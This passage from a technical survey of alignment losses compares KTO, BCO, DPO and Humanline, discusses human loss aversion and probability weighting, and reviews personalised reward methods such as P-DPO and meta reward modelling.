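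With equal weights and equal numbers of good and bad outputs, KTO's two average losses add up to $1 - \big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}[\sigma(u)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}[\sigma(u)]\big)$. If $\sigma(u)$ can be any function between 0 and 1, the largest value of the bracket is the total variation distance between $\mathcal{D}^+$ and $\mathcal{D}^-$. Suppose 60% of the answers with a thumbs up are short and 40% are long, and the shares are reversed for thumbs down. The distance is then 0.2, and the loss reaches its minimum of 0.8 when $\sigma(u)$ is 1 for short answers and 0 for long ones, an all-or-nothing target that even a slight majority would produce. BCO's best value for short answers is 0.6, the share of thumbs-up labels among them. In practice KTO seldom gets near its extreme target, because its gradient shrinks as $\sigma(u)$ approaches 0 or 1.

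Haldar and colleagues predict from this view that a model that learns to tell the two distributions apart should also develop different internal representations of safe and harmful prompts, a prediction that prospect theory does not offer. They found this separation in aligned models, and models with more of it resisted attacks better. Training on examples of complying with safe requests and refusing harmful ones produced more separation and safer models than training on ordinary preference pairs. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) extends the mathematics to rankings. But the framework covers KTO, BCO and DPO alike, so it does not by itself explain why one of them scores higher, and the class of human-aware losses has the same weakness.

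*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) argues that KTO relies on a specific model of human preference, which may be wrong. Its method learns from the same unpaired labels and, given enough data, converges to the distribution of preferred outputs, whatever rule people follow when they choose. In the example above, it would aim for short answers 60% of the time. The method uses the ratio between the distributions of preferred and non-preferred outputs, which can grow without limit where preferred outputs occur and non-preferred ones do not. According to *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026), this makes training unstable, and using a modified ratio that stays bounded fixes the problem.

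### Comparisons on later models

Jung and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models on HelpSteer2, a dataset with helpfulness ratings, and counted only the top rating as a thumbs up. IPO is a variant of DPO with extra protection against overfitting. The Arena-Hard scores are win rates against an early GPT-4, with margins of about two points.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3.1-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
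|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 26.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| IPO | 30.3 | 20.4 | 33.0 | 50.2 |
| KTO | 23.4 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| BCO | 28.6 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

KTO comes last among the four methods on AlpacaEval for both models, and on Qwen it scores below the untrained model. The settings may explain some of this. All methods used the same learning rate, $5\times10^{-7}$, which is a tenth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO, although they also used DPO's rate in most of their own comparisons. In a separate HelpSteer2 experiment, where KTO beat DPO only on the smaller models, 39% of the labels were thumbs up. Jung and colleagues say they corrected for this imbalance by raising $\lambda_U$ to 1.58, but that gives still more weight to the thumbs-down majority, and KTO's rule calls for raising $\lambda_D$ instead. Either the description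 is mistaken or the weighting put KTO at a disadvantage.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise reports that its own loss outperformed KTO on dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, even though KTO had an additional setting to tune. In both cases, the people who ran the comparison had designed the winning method. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* that studies usually examine one technique or one quality, although a method has to balance factuality, safety, conciseness, proactivity and diversity.

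KTO's results on reasoning models vary with the starting model. *MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer factual questions and used KTO as a baseline. With KTO, Qwen3-8B answered 35.5% of the questions in the NQ-Open test correctly, against 34.4% with supervised fine-tuning and 34.1% with no further training, but its factual accuracy in long answers was four points lower than with supervised fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B scored slightly lower with KTO than with no further training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 2.9% to 8.5% with KTO and to 10.9% with supervised fine-tuning. A model that gets almost everything wrong may gain more from copying correct answers than from learning which of its own answers are better.

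## How people perceive value and probability in model output

Work on human-aware losses since KTO still uses curves fitted to money gambles, without measuring how people judge text. Even for money, the standard curve describes an average, and many people differ greatly from it.

### Differences between people

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates of the loss-aversion factor $\lambda$ from 150 articles. The mean was 1.96, so losses counted for about twice as much as gains of the same size.

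Most measurements of loss aversion come from laboratories, usually with students. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered a representative sample of 1,000 American adults a coin toss that would win them $10 or cost them $12. The bet loses a dollar on average, yet 60% took it, compared with 28% of students. Economists had predicted that about 30% of each group would take it.

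Chapman and colleagues then estimated $\lambda$ for each person from 20 choices, with a program picking each question based on the earlier answers. In this sample, 57% were loss tolerant, meaning their $\lambda$ was below 1. A third had a $\lambda$ below 0.57 and a third had one above 1.23. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, a person with a $\lambda$ of 0.57 would accept a coin toss that could lose them $100 if the prize were $53. A person with a $\lambda$ of 1.23 would want a prize of $127, about half of what Tversky and Kahneman's median person would want.

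The program started from the assumption that people are strongly loss averse, so it is unlikely to have created this result. A general taste for gambling doesn't explain it either, since 90% of the sample were risk averse. Many earlier studies never offered a losing bet, so they couldn't have detected strong loss tolerance. The trait is moderately stable. In another of the surveys, estimates taken six months apart correlated at 0.38, about the same as for risk aversion.

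If judgements of text vary this much, a single pair of weights for desirable and undesirable outputs will suit few people. Annotators may also differ systematically from users, as the students did from other adults.

### Earlier models of biased people

Robotics researchers used prospect theory before language model researchers did. Researchers in robotics usually assumed that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they are more likely to choose an option the higher its expected reward. For two options, this model is the Bradley-Terry formula with expected rewards as the scores.

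In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 50 people which of two cup towers they would build with a robot. A stable tower earned a sure 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed four times out of five, for an average of 21. Most people chose the stable tower. Prospect theory can reproduce that majority, but the noisily rational model cannot, because it always assigns a probability of at least one half to the option with the higher average.

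Kwon and colleagues then had ten people build towers with a real robot arm. When the robot used prospect theory to predict which cup its partner would take, it got in the way less and the pair finished sooner. In a separate driving survey of 30 people, most said they would stop at a yellow light even when it had only a 5% chance of turning red and stopping was the worse choice on average. Prospect theory fitted these answers better, but Kwon and colleagues scored both models on the same choices they had used to fit them, which favours the model with more parameters. The robot's predictions also required known points and odds, which a chat assistant doesn't have.

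In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people so that they would know what each one wanted. They gave each simulated person one bias, such as shortsightedness, optimism or a prospect-theory value curve, and had a program infer the person's goals from their behaviour. When the program wrongly assumed noisy rationality, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. Assuming the right type of bias often gave much better results, even with the wrong parameters.

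Some biases made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned further ahead behaved much the same whatever they valued, while shortsighted drivers behaved differently if they cared enough about speed. The prospect-theory curve was the only bias that gave no such advantage in the main tests. These results support modelling how people judge, but they also make it important to pick the right bias. Nobody has established that loss aversion is the main bias when people read.

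### Probability weighting

Prospect theory's weighting function, which KTO leaves out, describes how people misjudge chances. Suppose a gamble pays $100 with a probability of 20%, pays $50 with a probability of 60%, and costs $100 with a probability of 20%. Its average return is $30. To find how much weight a person gives each prize, one takes the probability $a$ of doing at least that well and transforms it:

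$$\Omega(a) = \frac{a^{\gamma}}{\big(a^{\gamma} + (1-a)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

For most people $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 would leave probabilities unchanged. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the 20% chance of winning $100 becomes a weight of 0.26. The 80% chance of winning at least $50 becomes 0.60, so the $50 prize alone gets $0.60 - 0.26 = 0.34$. The loss is the worst outcome and also gets 0.26 if the same $\gamma$ applies. The two extreme outcomes therefore count for more than their probabilities, while the $50 prize counts for much less than its 60% chance.

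Distorted probability weights can reverse a decision. With Tversky and Kahneman's median value curve and the true probabilities, the gamble has a felt value of +4.4, so the person would accept it. With the distorted weights, the value is −8.2 and the person would refuse. Someone with the same distortion but a $\lambda$ of 0.57 would still accept, because the gamble's felt value would be +17.

Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, analysed 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering 52,000 people. The average sensitivity to changes in probability was 0.68, where 1 means full sensitivity. They estimated a 99% chance that a new study would find a value below 1, but could say little about how far below. The study features they recorded explained only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity, and the method of asking mattered most.

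Their analysis covers only experiments in which people are told the odds. When people instead learn the odds by sampling outcomes, many studies find the opposite distortion, in which people give rare outcomes too little weight. Users of a chat assistant are closer to the second situation, because they learn how likely a brilliant or useless answer is from the answers they get.

### Humanline's argument

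Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) reintroduced the weighting function in *Humanline*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. They used it to explain why training on fresh answers usually works better than training on stored ones.

As in KTO, the outcome of an answer is its implied reward. Liu and colleagues assume that people perceive the probabilities of a model's outputs with the same distortion as the probabilities in a gamble. If people perceive the distribution $\omega$ while the training outputs come from the distribution $Q$, the average values under the two distributions differ by a limited amount:

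$$\big|u(\omega) - u(Q)\big| \;\le\; V\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\omega\,\|\,Q)}$$

Here $V$ is the largest absolute felt value that any output can have. Developers can therefore keep the error small by training on outputs that occur about as often as people think they do. If people's perceived probabilities are a distorted version of the policy's own, fresh samples from the policy should match them fairly closely. Stored answers from a much weaker or stronger model could match them poorly.

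Liu and colleagues prove the bound, but they support the comparison between fresh and stored data only with an informal argument and a sketch of the curves. The argument also requires people's expectations to follow the policy as it changes during training, although users never see most of its intermediate versions.

Their second claim concerns PPO's clipping, which its inventors introduced to keep training stable. Suppose a developer wants to turn outputs from the reference model into a sample that matches $\omega$. One way is to discard some of them at random, with probabilities chosen so that the rest have the right distribution. For a long answer with a tiny probability $p$, the weighting function is close to $p^\gamma$. Since $p$ is a product of token probabilities, the discarding can go token by token. The procedure rejects a token if

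$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})} < M B, \qquad B \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\gamma, 1),$$

where $M$ is an upper limit on the ratio and $B$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

To get from here to PPO, Liu and colleagues add a second test that rejects tokens whose ratio is too high. They also let the Beta distributions have any parameters and shrink the randomness to zero, so each threshold becomes a fixed number. Setting the thresholds to $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ gives PPO's clipping range. In both procedures, tokens outside the range add nothing to the gradient of the clipped term.

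On this basis they describe PPO and GRPO as already being "perceptual losses", but the proof supports a weaker claim. The human curve requires a Beta distribution with its first parameter at most 1 and its second exactly 1, whereas the proof obtains clipping by sending both parameters to infinity. In that limit, $\gamma$ no longer describes human perception, and the same construction could yield almost any clipping range. The approximation $p^\gamma$ also assumes that outputs more extreme than the one in question have almost no combined probability, which cannot be true of a typical output.

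### Humanline's two changes and their tests

The method can work even if the theory behind it is wrong. It modifies any loss that uses both a policy and a reference model, including DPO, KTO and GRPO.

The first change is delayed syncing. Every $k$ steps, the training program copies the policy's weights into the reference model after computing the loss but before updating the policy. With $k = 1$, the reference model is always one update behind. Liu and colleagues reason that people's standards shift as a model improves, so the reference model should shift too. Copying the weights after the update instead, which makes the two models briefly identical, led to much worse scores.

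The second change clips every token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before it enters the loss. If the policy makes a token ten times as likely as the reference model does, the loss uses a ratio of 4.48, and small changes in that token's probability no longer affect training. PPO clips inside its loss, where the unclipped ratio can still have an effect.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback. They used a reward model to pick the better and the worse answer to each prompt, for both stored and fresh data. They then used GPT-4.1 to compare the trained models' answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rates below include AlpacaEval's correction for answer length, with standard errors of about 1.3 points.

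| Loss | Stored answers | Stored answers, Humanline | Fresh answers | Fresh answers, Humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| DPO | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 26.8 |
| GRPO | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |

Models trained on fresh answers won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as those trained on stored ones, and Humanline closed the gap. With GRPO, Humanline took about twice as long as ordinary training on stored answers, while training on fresh answers took more than twelve times as long. The comparison was not ideal for GRPO, which normally uses larger groups of answers but was given two per prompt here so that models trained with each of the three losses had the same amount of data.

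The match also depends partly on the correction for length. Without it, KTO with Humanline won 14.7% of comparisons, hardly more than the 14.1% for ordinary KTO on stored answers and well below the 19.5% for KTO on fresh ones. For DPO on the larger Gemma-2-27B, Humanline and fresh answers had win rates of 67.5% and 66.5% with the correction, but 61.4% and 74.2% without it. The correction is meant to offset AI judges' tendency to favour longer answers, so the corrected figures are probably fairer, but equal performance is less certain than it appears from the table.

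Humanline works best with stored answers that resemble what the model would have written itself. Training on the quarter of answers to which the initial model assigned the lowest probabilities gave significantly worse results. Gemma-2-27B caught up with fresh-answer training when the stored answers came from the smaller Gemma-2-9B, but reached only 56.3% when they came from Llama-3-8B.

Most of the improvement came from syncing. Without it, the model did about as badly as with ordinary training on stored answers, although syncing alone did not close the gap. The perceptual explanation does not account well for this, because the weighting function motivates the clipping and has little to do with the syncing. Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO lost little performance when the model writing the answers lagged ten updates behind, which also suggests that perfectly fresh data matter less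 than keeping the parts of the training system reasonably up to date.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO and a reward based mainly on whether the final answer was correct. Instead of sampling new solutions at every step, they sampled 64 times as many every 64 steps. This made ordinary GRPO significantly worse, but GRPO with Humanline solved 59.3% of the test problems after 1,600 steps, the same as ordinary GRPO with new solutions sampled at every step.

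Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception might matter even in mathematics because the model reasons in language, though it has no obvious bearing on whether a sum is right. A simpler explanation for the mathematics results is that limiting large probability ratios keeps training stable when solutions were sampled from an outdated policy, up to 64 steps earlier. The best syncing rate also differed between tasks. Syncing at every step worked for following instructions but made the mathematics training collapse, and syncing every 12 to 24 steps prevented this. This difference looks more like a trade-off between speed and stability than a fixed property of human readers.

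Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the human curve. They consider it intractable to measure the curve over the huge range of possible outputs, and ask whether $\gamma$ should differ between users. In Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, Ethayarajh says that the shape of the distortion "is consistent across humans". Imai and colleagues' results for gambles with stated odds support this claim about the direction of the distortion, but its size varies widely. Ethayarajh also says that GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, used a related approach, learning from answers written by a slightly older version of itself. This is evidence that the technique is practical, but it does not test the assumption about how people perceive probability.

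### Loss aversion in language models

Humanline's tests used no human judges. A reward model or an answer checker supplied the training signal, and GPT-4.1 rated the instruction-following results. If the method works because it matches human perception, these automatic scores would have to reflect that perception closely enough to favour the method's outputs.

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), nine chat models chose between sure sums and 50:50 gambles with stakes of £0.20 to £12. Estimates of $\lambda$ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 in studies of people. Most of the models took the option with the higher average payoff, and preferred the sure sum when the averages were equal.

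Other experiments also found that human-like loss aversion is weak or unreliable in these systems. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found a $\lambda$ of about 1 in the reasoning versions of Qwen3. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reports that prospect theory fits larger models better, but that some weigh losses more heavily and others gains. The probability curve that Humanline assumes may not fit these systems either. In the task used in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), the models treated likely events as even likelier and unlikely ones as even less likely, which is the reverse of that curve.

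Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how good or bad each outcome would feel. When rating one outcome at a time, eight of the nine models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash gave large gains almost the highest possible rating but placed large losses only halfway down the negative side. Ratings also rose so steeply with the first few pence that larger sums added little. When two of the models repeated the task with all the outcomes in one prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the amounts, and the extra weight on gains disappeared.

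If the same happens with text, an AI judge that rates answers one at a time, as in binary feedback, could penalise bad answers too lightly and barely distinguish good answers from excellent ones. A judge that compares answers side by side would weigh good and bad more evenly but would still lack the loss aversion of many human readers. With either judge, a training loss that protects users from disappointing answers might score no better for doing so. KTO's lead over DPO was wider with human judges than with GPT-4, which would fit this explanation if the difference was not due to chance. However, the models in Marks and Vollberg's study rated money in the first person, and a judge told to predict a particular user's reaction to an answer might behave differently.

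### Measuring the curve on text

To settle whether human-aware losses need a human curve, researchers would have to measure such curves on text and then train with them. Chapman and colleagues' method could be adapted for the measurement. A participant might choose between an assistant that always gives a decent answer about a sprained ankle and one that gives an excellent answer with probability $q$ and a poor one otherwise. A program would adjust $q$ until the participant had no preference. If that happened at $q = 0.7$, then ignoring probability weighting, the drop from decent to poor would matter $0.7/0.3 \approx 2.3$ times as much to the participant as the rise from decent to excellent.

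That ratio alone would not demonstrate loss aversion, because the poor answer might just be much worse. The experimenters would also have to change participants' reference points, for example by having some use an excellent assistant and others a mediocre one for the week before. If loss aversion applies to text, the same two answers should differ more in value to people who see both as disappointing than to people who see both as improvements. Some participants should read the odds and others should learn them from a series of answers, because the two procedures distort judgements of gambles in opposite ways. Repeating the test months later would show how stable each person's curve is.

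The second part is to train models that differ only in their curves: each participant's own, the group's average, another participant's chosen at random, and the plain sigmoid that tolerates wrong labels. Participants would then compare the models' answers to new questions without knowing which model wrote them. Comparing a person's own curve with a stranger's would be most informative, because those two models differ only in whether the curve fits the reader. If people preferred their own model 55% of the time, detecting this reliably would take about 780 independent comparisons, more than three times as many as Ethayarajh and colleagues collected for each version of their model.

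## How an objective can adapt to each user

Researchers who adapt models to individuals learn which answers each person prefers and build those preferences into the reward or the policy. Most have not measured anyone's value curve.

A personalised policy, $\pi_\theta(y|x,u)$, uses both the prompt $x$ and information $u$ about the user, so two people who send the same prompt can get different answers. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) divides $u$ into an identifier, such as an account number, and optional text, such as a self-description. When both are missing, the policy gives a generic answer.

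Adapting to a group is coarser than adapting to each user. If $u$ holds only an age bracket and a country, everyone who shares both is treated the same, even if one person wants three lines about a sprained ankle and another wants a page. Following an instruction doesn't require $u$, because a request to keep the answer short is part of the prompt and anyone who typed it would get a short answer.

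Playing a persona changes an assistant's manner but does not depend on who is asking. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) used written critiques to train warm, impersonal, concise and thorough versions of an assistant, and a router that reads the conversation and picks one version or a blend of two. They do not tune anything to individual users, so two users with identical conversations get the same persona.

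### Personal rewards and personal value functions

With a subscript for the user, the core of a human-aware loss is

$$v_u\big(r_u(x,y) - z_u\big),$$

where $r_u$ is the user's reward, $z_u$ the reference point and $v_u$ the value function. Most personalisation methods vary only $r_u$, or the policy that implies it. Ethayarajh and colleagues asked about the other two parts, and a good personal reward does not answer their question. Suppose two users agree in every comparison that a full explanation of ankle treatment beats a short one and that both beat a wrong one. The same reward could describe both of them. But if one is far more loss averse, they would disagree about an assistant that usually gives excellent answers and occasionally gives terrible ones.

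A personal reward captures how firm someone's preference is, which pooled labels do not. But the same logistic curve converts reward gaps into probabilities for every user, and it gives losses no extra weight. Li and colleagues note that their method works with any preference loss. Applied to KTO, it would personalise the implied reward, but all users would still share the same curve and the same weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$.

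### A learned vector for each user

Li and colleagues' framework, Personalized RLHF (P-RLHF), adds a small user model that turns an identifier into a user embedding. In their experiments, the embedding usually consists of ten tokens, which the system places before the prompt. The language model processes them like ten extra words, although their values need not match those of any real words. Any text about the user goes in as ordinary tokens.

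Training adjusts the embeddings and the language model together. The P-DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{P-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\log\sigma\big(\Delta_\theta(u)\big) + (1-\alpha)\log\sigma\big(\Delta_\theta(u_0)\big)\Big],$$

$$\Delta_\theta(u) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x,u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x,u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}.$$

$\Delta_\theta(u)$ is the usual gap in implied reward between the preferred and the rejected answer, computed with the user's embedding. The term with $u_0$ repeats each comparison with the identifier of a generic user, so the generic embedding is trained on everyone's comparisons. The reference model does not depend on the user. $\alpha$ balances the two terms. In one test, raising it from 0.5 to 1, which removes the generic term, increased accuracy for known users from 91.0% to 93.5%, but accuracy for new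 users fluctuated sharply during training.

Storing a full embedding for everyone takes a lot of space. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model one token embedding has 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token block has 40,960 and 1,500 users would need 61 million. Li and colleagues therefore also tried a shared bank $V$ of $K$ blocks, with $K$ weights per user:

$$e_i = V w_i$$

With $K = 10$, the bank holds about 410,000 numbers and each user adds ten. A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two blocks gets a blend of them. Feedback from one person also improves blocks that others use. The developer trains and stores a single language model for all users. A new user starts with the generic embedding plus any text they supply, and gets their own vector only after their comparisons are included in another round of training.

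In a controlled test, Li and colleagues took the ten annotators who had labelled the most comparisons in a dataset of Reddit summaries, about 2,300 each, and replaced their real choices with simulated ones. Seven always preferred the longer summary, and three always preferred the shorter one. P-DPO ranked 91.0% of new pairs correctly for these ten, compared with 58.9% for DPO. For the three who preferred shorter summaries, P-DPO was right 94.4% of the time and DPO 25.1%. For other annotators, whose vectors the model had never learned, both methods scored about 55%.

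When the P-DPO model wrote summaries for the three users who liked short ones, it produced empty text. Li and colleagues had predicted this and count it as correct behaviour. If a user always chooses the shorter text, the Bradley-Terry formula implies an infinite gap in reward, and the shortest possible text is an empty one. No real person who likes short summaries wants an empty one. Labels pooled across users would have pushed the model back towards longer text. A personal vector removes that restraint, so the model can take a simple pattern in one person's choices too far.

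The tests on richer preferences relied on AI judges. PRISM is a dataset of chatbot conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated the answers. The best P-DPO model trained on it won 65.8% of its comparisons with DPO. GPT-4o judged these comparisons by playing each participant, based on their profile and past ratings. With only 76 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 points, and because ties counted as wins for both sides, evenly matched models would each score above 50%. A version without any text about the users won 65.4% on a larger sample of 256 turns. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested P-DPO with 530 of the PRISM participants and found it only marginally better than DPO trained on everyone's pooled preferences.

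### Shared base rewards with personal weights

A faster way to serve newcomers is to learn a few general reward functions in advance and fit only each person's weights on them. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write user $i$'s reward as

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{i,j}\,\phi_j(x,y) = w_i^\top\phi(x,y),$$

where a neural network computes the $J$ base rewards $\phi_j$. To learn them, one can picture a table with a row for each user, a column for each pair of answers, and the user's choice in each cell. The method looks for a few patterns that reproduce the table when combined with different weights, much as a film service does with ratings. This requires several people to judge the same pair. PRISM's participants each wrote their own prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models supply 50 simulated judgements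 per prompt.

The patterns have no names. They are also not unique, because one can mix the base rewards together and reverse the mixing in the weights without changing the total reward. To name them, Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe the answers that scored highest and lowest on each, and got labels such as "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

Suppose two of the base rewards measure how brief and how detailed an answer is. For comparison $s$, let $d_s$ be the chosen answer's two scores minus the rejected answer's. Finding a new user's weights is then a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights:

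$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \sum_s -\log\sigma\big(w^\top d_s\big) + \frac{c}{2}\|w\|^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat w = \frac{1}{c}\sum_s \sigma\big(-\hat w^\top d_s\big)\,d_s$$

In the right-hand equation, each comparison shifts the weights towards the features the chosen answer had more of. The shift is larger when the fitted model gives more probability to the opposite choice. The table shows one user with $c = 1$. In the last column, the short ankle answer scores 1 for brevity and 0 for detail, and the long one scores 0 for brevity and 1 for detail.

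| The user's choice | $d_s$ | Weight on "brief" | Weight on "detailed" | Chance of preferring the long ankle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| A long, full answer over a short, thin one | (−1, 1) | −0.34 | 0.34 | 66% |
| The more detailed of two equally long answers | (0, 1) | −0.29 | 0.63 | 71% |
| The briefer of two equally detailed answers | (1, 0) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 64% |

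The first choice could mean that the user likes detail or dislikes brevity, so the model gives both explanations equal credit. The third choice makes the weight on "brief" positive, because this user wants detail without padding.

The system can also choose which questions to ask. The first comparison gave information about the trade-off between brevity and detail, but none about answers that have more of both. The most informative next question would therefore compare a brief, detailed answer with a long one that has little detail. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

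The language model does not change. It can, for example, write several answers and return the one with the highest personal reward, so personalisation requires extra computation for every answer. A new user who has not made any comparisons has weights of zero and gets the standard model.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on 28 volunteers, each of whom compared 30 pairs of answers. Each volunteer's first 15 choices set their weights. In the other 15, volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's standard one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57 to 77%). This is one of the few studies in which real people judged answers made for them. However, the base rewards came from simulated users. The study also didn't give volunteers answers made with someone else's weights, so part of the gain could come from changes that most people would like.

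Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replace the regression with a second network, called an encoder. It takes a few of the user's comparisons $\mathcal{C}_u$ and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden vector $z$. The reward model then scores answers with $z$ as an additional input. Training maximises

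$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\psi(z|\mathcal{C}_u)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w,z) - r_\phi(x,y_l,z)\big)\Big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\psi(z|\mathcal{C}_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The expectation is high when $z$ helps to predict the same user's other choices. The KL term keeps the distribution over $z$ close to a standard one, $p(z)$, unless the comparisons justify moving it. A new user answers between two and eight questions, and the encoder infers $z$ from the answers without further training. The reward can depend on $z$ in any way, not just through a weighted sum.

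Poddar and colleagues ran into a problem with scale. Comparisons leave the size of the rewards loosely determined, so they can differ greatly between users and disrupt the training of a single policy for everyone. In simulated robot tasks they replaced the reward with the average chance that the user would prefer an outcome $y$ to other outcomes $y'$ in the data:

$$\tilde r(y,z) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(y,z) - r(y',z)\big)\big]$$

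This resembles a personal reference point because it measures each outcome as a gain or loss relative to alternatives that the same user has valued. The curve is still the same logistic function for all users.

In their language experiments, Poddar and colleagues measured only how well the reward model predicted the choices of simulated users. Two users judged answers from the UltraFeedback dataset, one by helpfulness and the other by honesty. With GPT-2 as the base model, variational preference learning predicted 74.8% of their choices correctly, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary reward model. The ordinary model had little chance of doing better, because Poddar and colleagues had removed the pairs of answers on which the two users agreed. With four users, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%.

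The advantage disappeared in a test on real people's choices. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on 1,287 PRISM participants, with about three conversations per person to fit on. A single reward model for everybody predicted 64.4% of choices correctly, and variational preference learning predicted 64.3%. LoRe predicted 63.0%; much like Shenfeld and colleagues' method, it fits personal weights on shared base rewards. Cai and colleagues argue that personal weights fitted from scratch overfit such sparse feedback.

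Their own method, Meta Reward Modeling, keeps the weighted sum but learns where the weights should start. For each training user, it takes one gradient step from the shared starting weights $w_0$ on a tenth of that user's comparisons, and then checks the result on the rest:

$$w_i = w_0 - \eta\,\nabla_w \mathcal{L}_i^{\text{fit}}(w_0), \qquad \min_{w_0,\,\phi}\ \sum_i a_i\,\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{check}}(w_i)$$

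The outer minimisation differentiates through the gradient step, so it favours starting weights from which a small amount of feedback leads to good predictions. For the user in the table, starting at 0.2 for "brief" and 0.6 for "detailed" and taking one step of size 0.5 on the same three comparisons would give weights of 0.22 and 0.98. A new user who has given no feedback gets $w_0$, which already reflects what people tend to like.

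The factor $a_i = \sigma\big((\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{check}} - \tau)/\gamma\big)$ gives more influence to users whom the model predicts badly. With the settings that Cai and colleagues chose, a user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold $\tau$ has a factor of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it has a factor of 0.27. The nested training takes more computation than ordinary training, but it is done only once. Adapting to each person afterwards requires a single step and two stored weights.

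On PRISM, this method predicted 65.3% of choices correctly, 0.9 points more than the single model for all users. About half of that lead comes from building on a newer pretrained reward model. With the older one, which most of the competing methods used, the method scored 64.9%. On the Reddit summaries, with up to 100 comparisons per person, the lead was 1.8 points, or 1.0 with the older reward model. All of these labels came from real people, but Cai and colleagues generated no text, so nobody knows whether users would notice the difference.

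They also report that accuracy was 37.9% for the tenth of PRISM users with the lowest accuracy, below the 50% expected from random guessing. This could largely be due to the small number of comparisons per user, about ten from three test conversations of about three turns each. Even if the model were 65% accurate for every user, the lowest-scoring tenth would still score about 37% by chance.

### Why the training users need to differ

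A weighted sum of base rewards can express only the tastes those rewards cover. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks which training users make it possible to learn the right base rewards.

The theorem assumes a finite set of users whose true rewards are all weighted sums of the same unknown base rewards. Users choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, or its extension to more than two answers. The candidate models must form a closed and bounded set, with scores that vary continuously. For every user and almost every prompt, one answer must beat all the others by at least a fixed margin. Kang measures success by regret, the reward a user loses when the system recommends its top-scoring answer instead of the best one for that user.

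Suppose the learned base rewards are wrong by $g(x,y)$, a vector with one error for each base reward. User $i$'s reward is then wrong by $w_i^\top g$, and the average squared error over users and answers is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w_i^\top g)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[g^\top G\,g\big], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\big[w_i w_i^\top\big].$$

If this quantity is zero, nobody's choices can reveal the error. The diversity condition requires the quantity to stay above a fixed positive level for every wrong model that has nearly the right user weights but would still recommend worse answers. The condition excludes errors that never change the best answer, because they are harmless.

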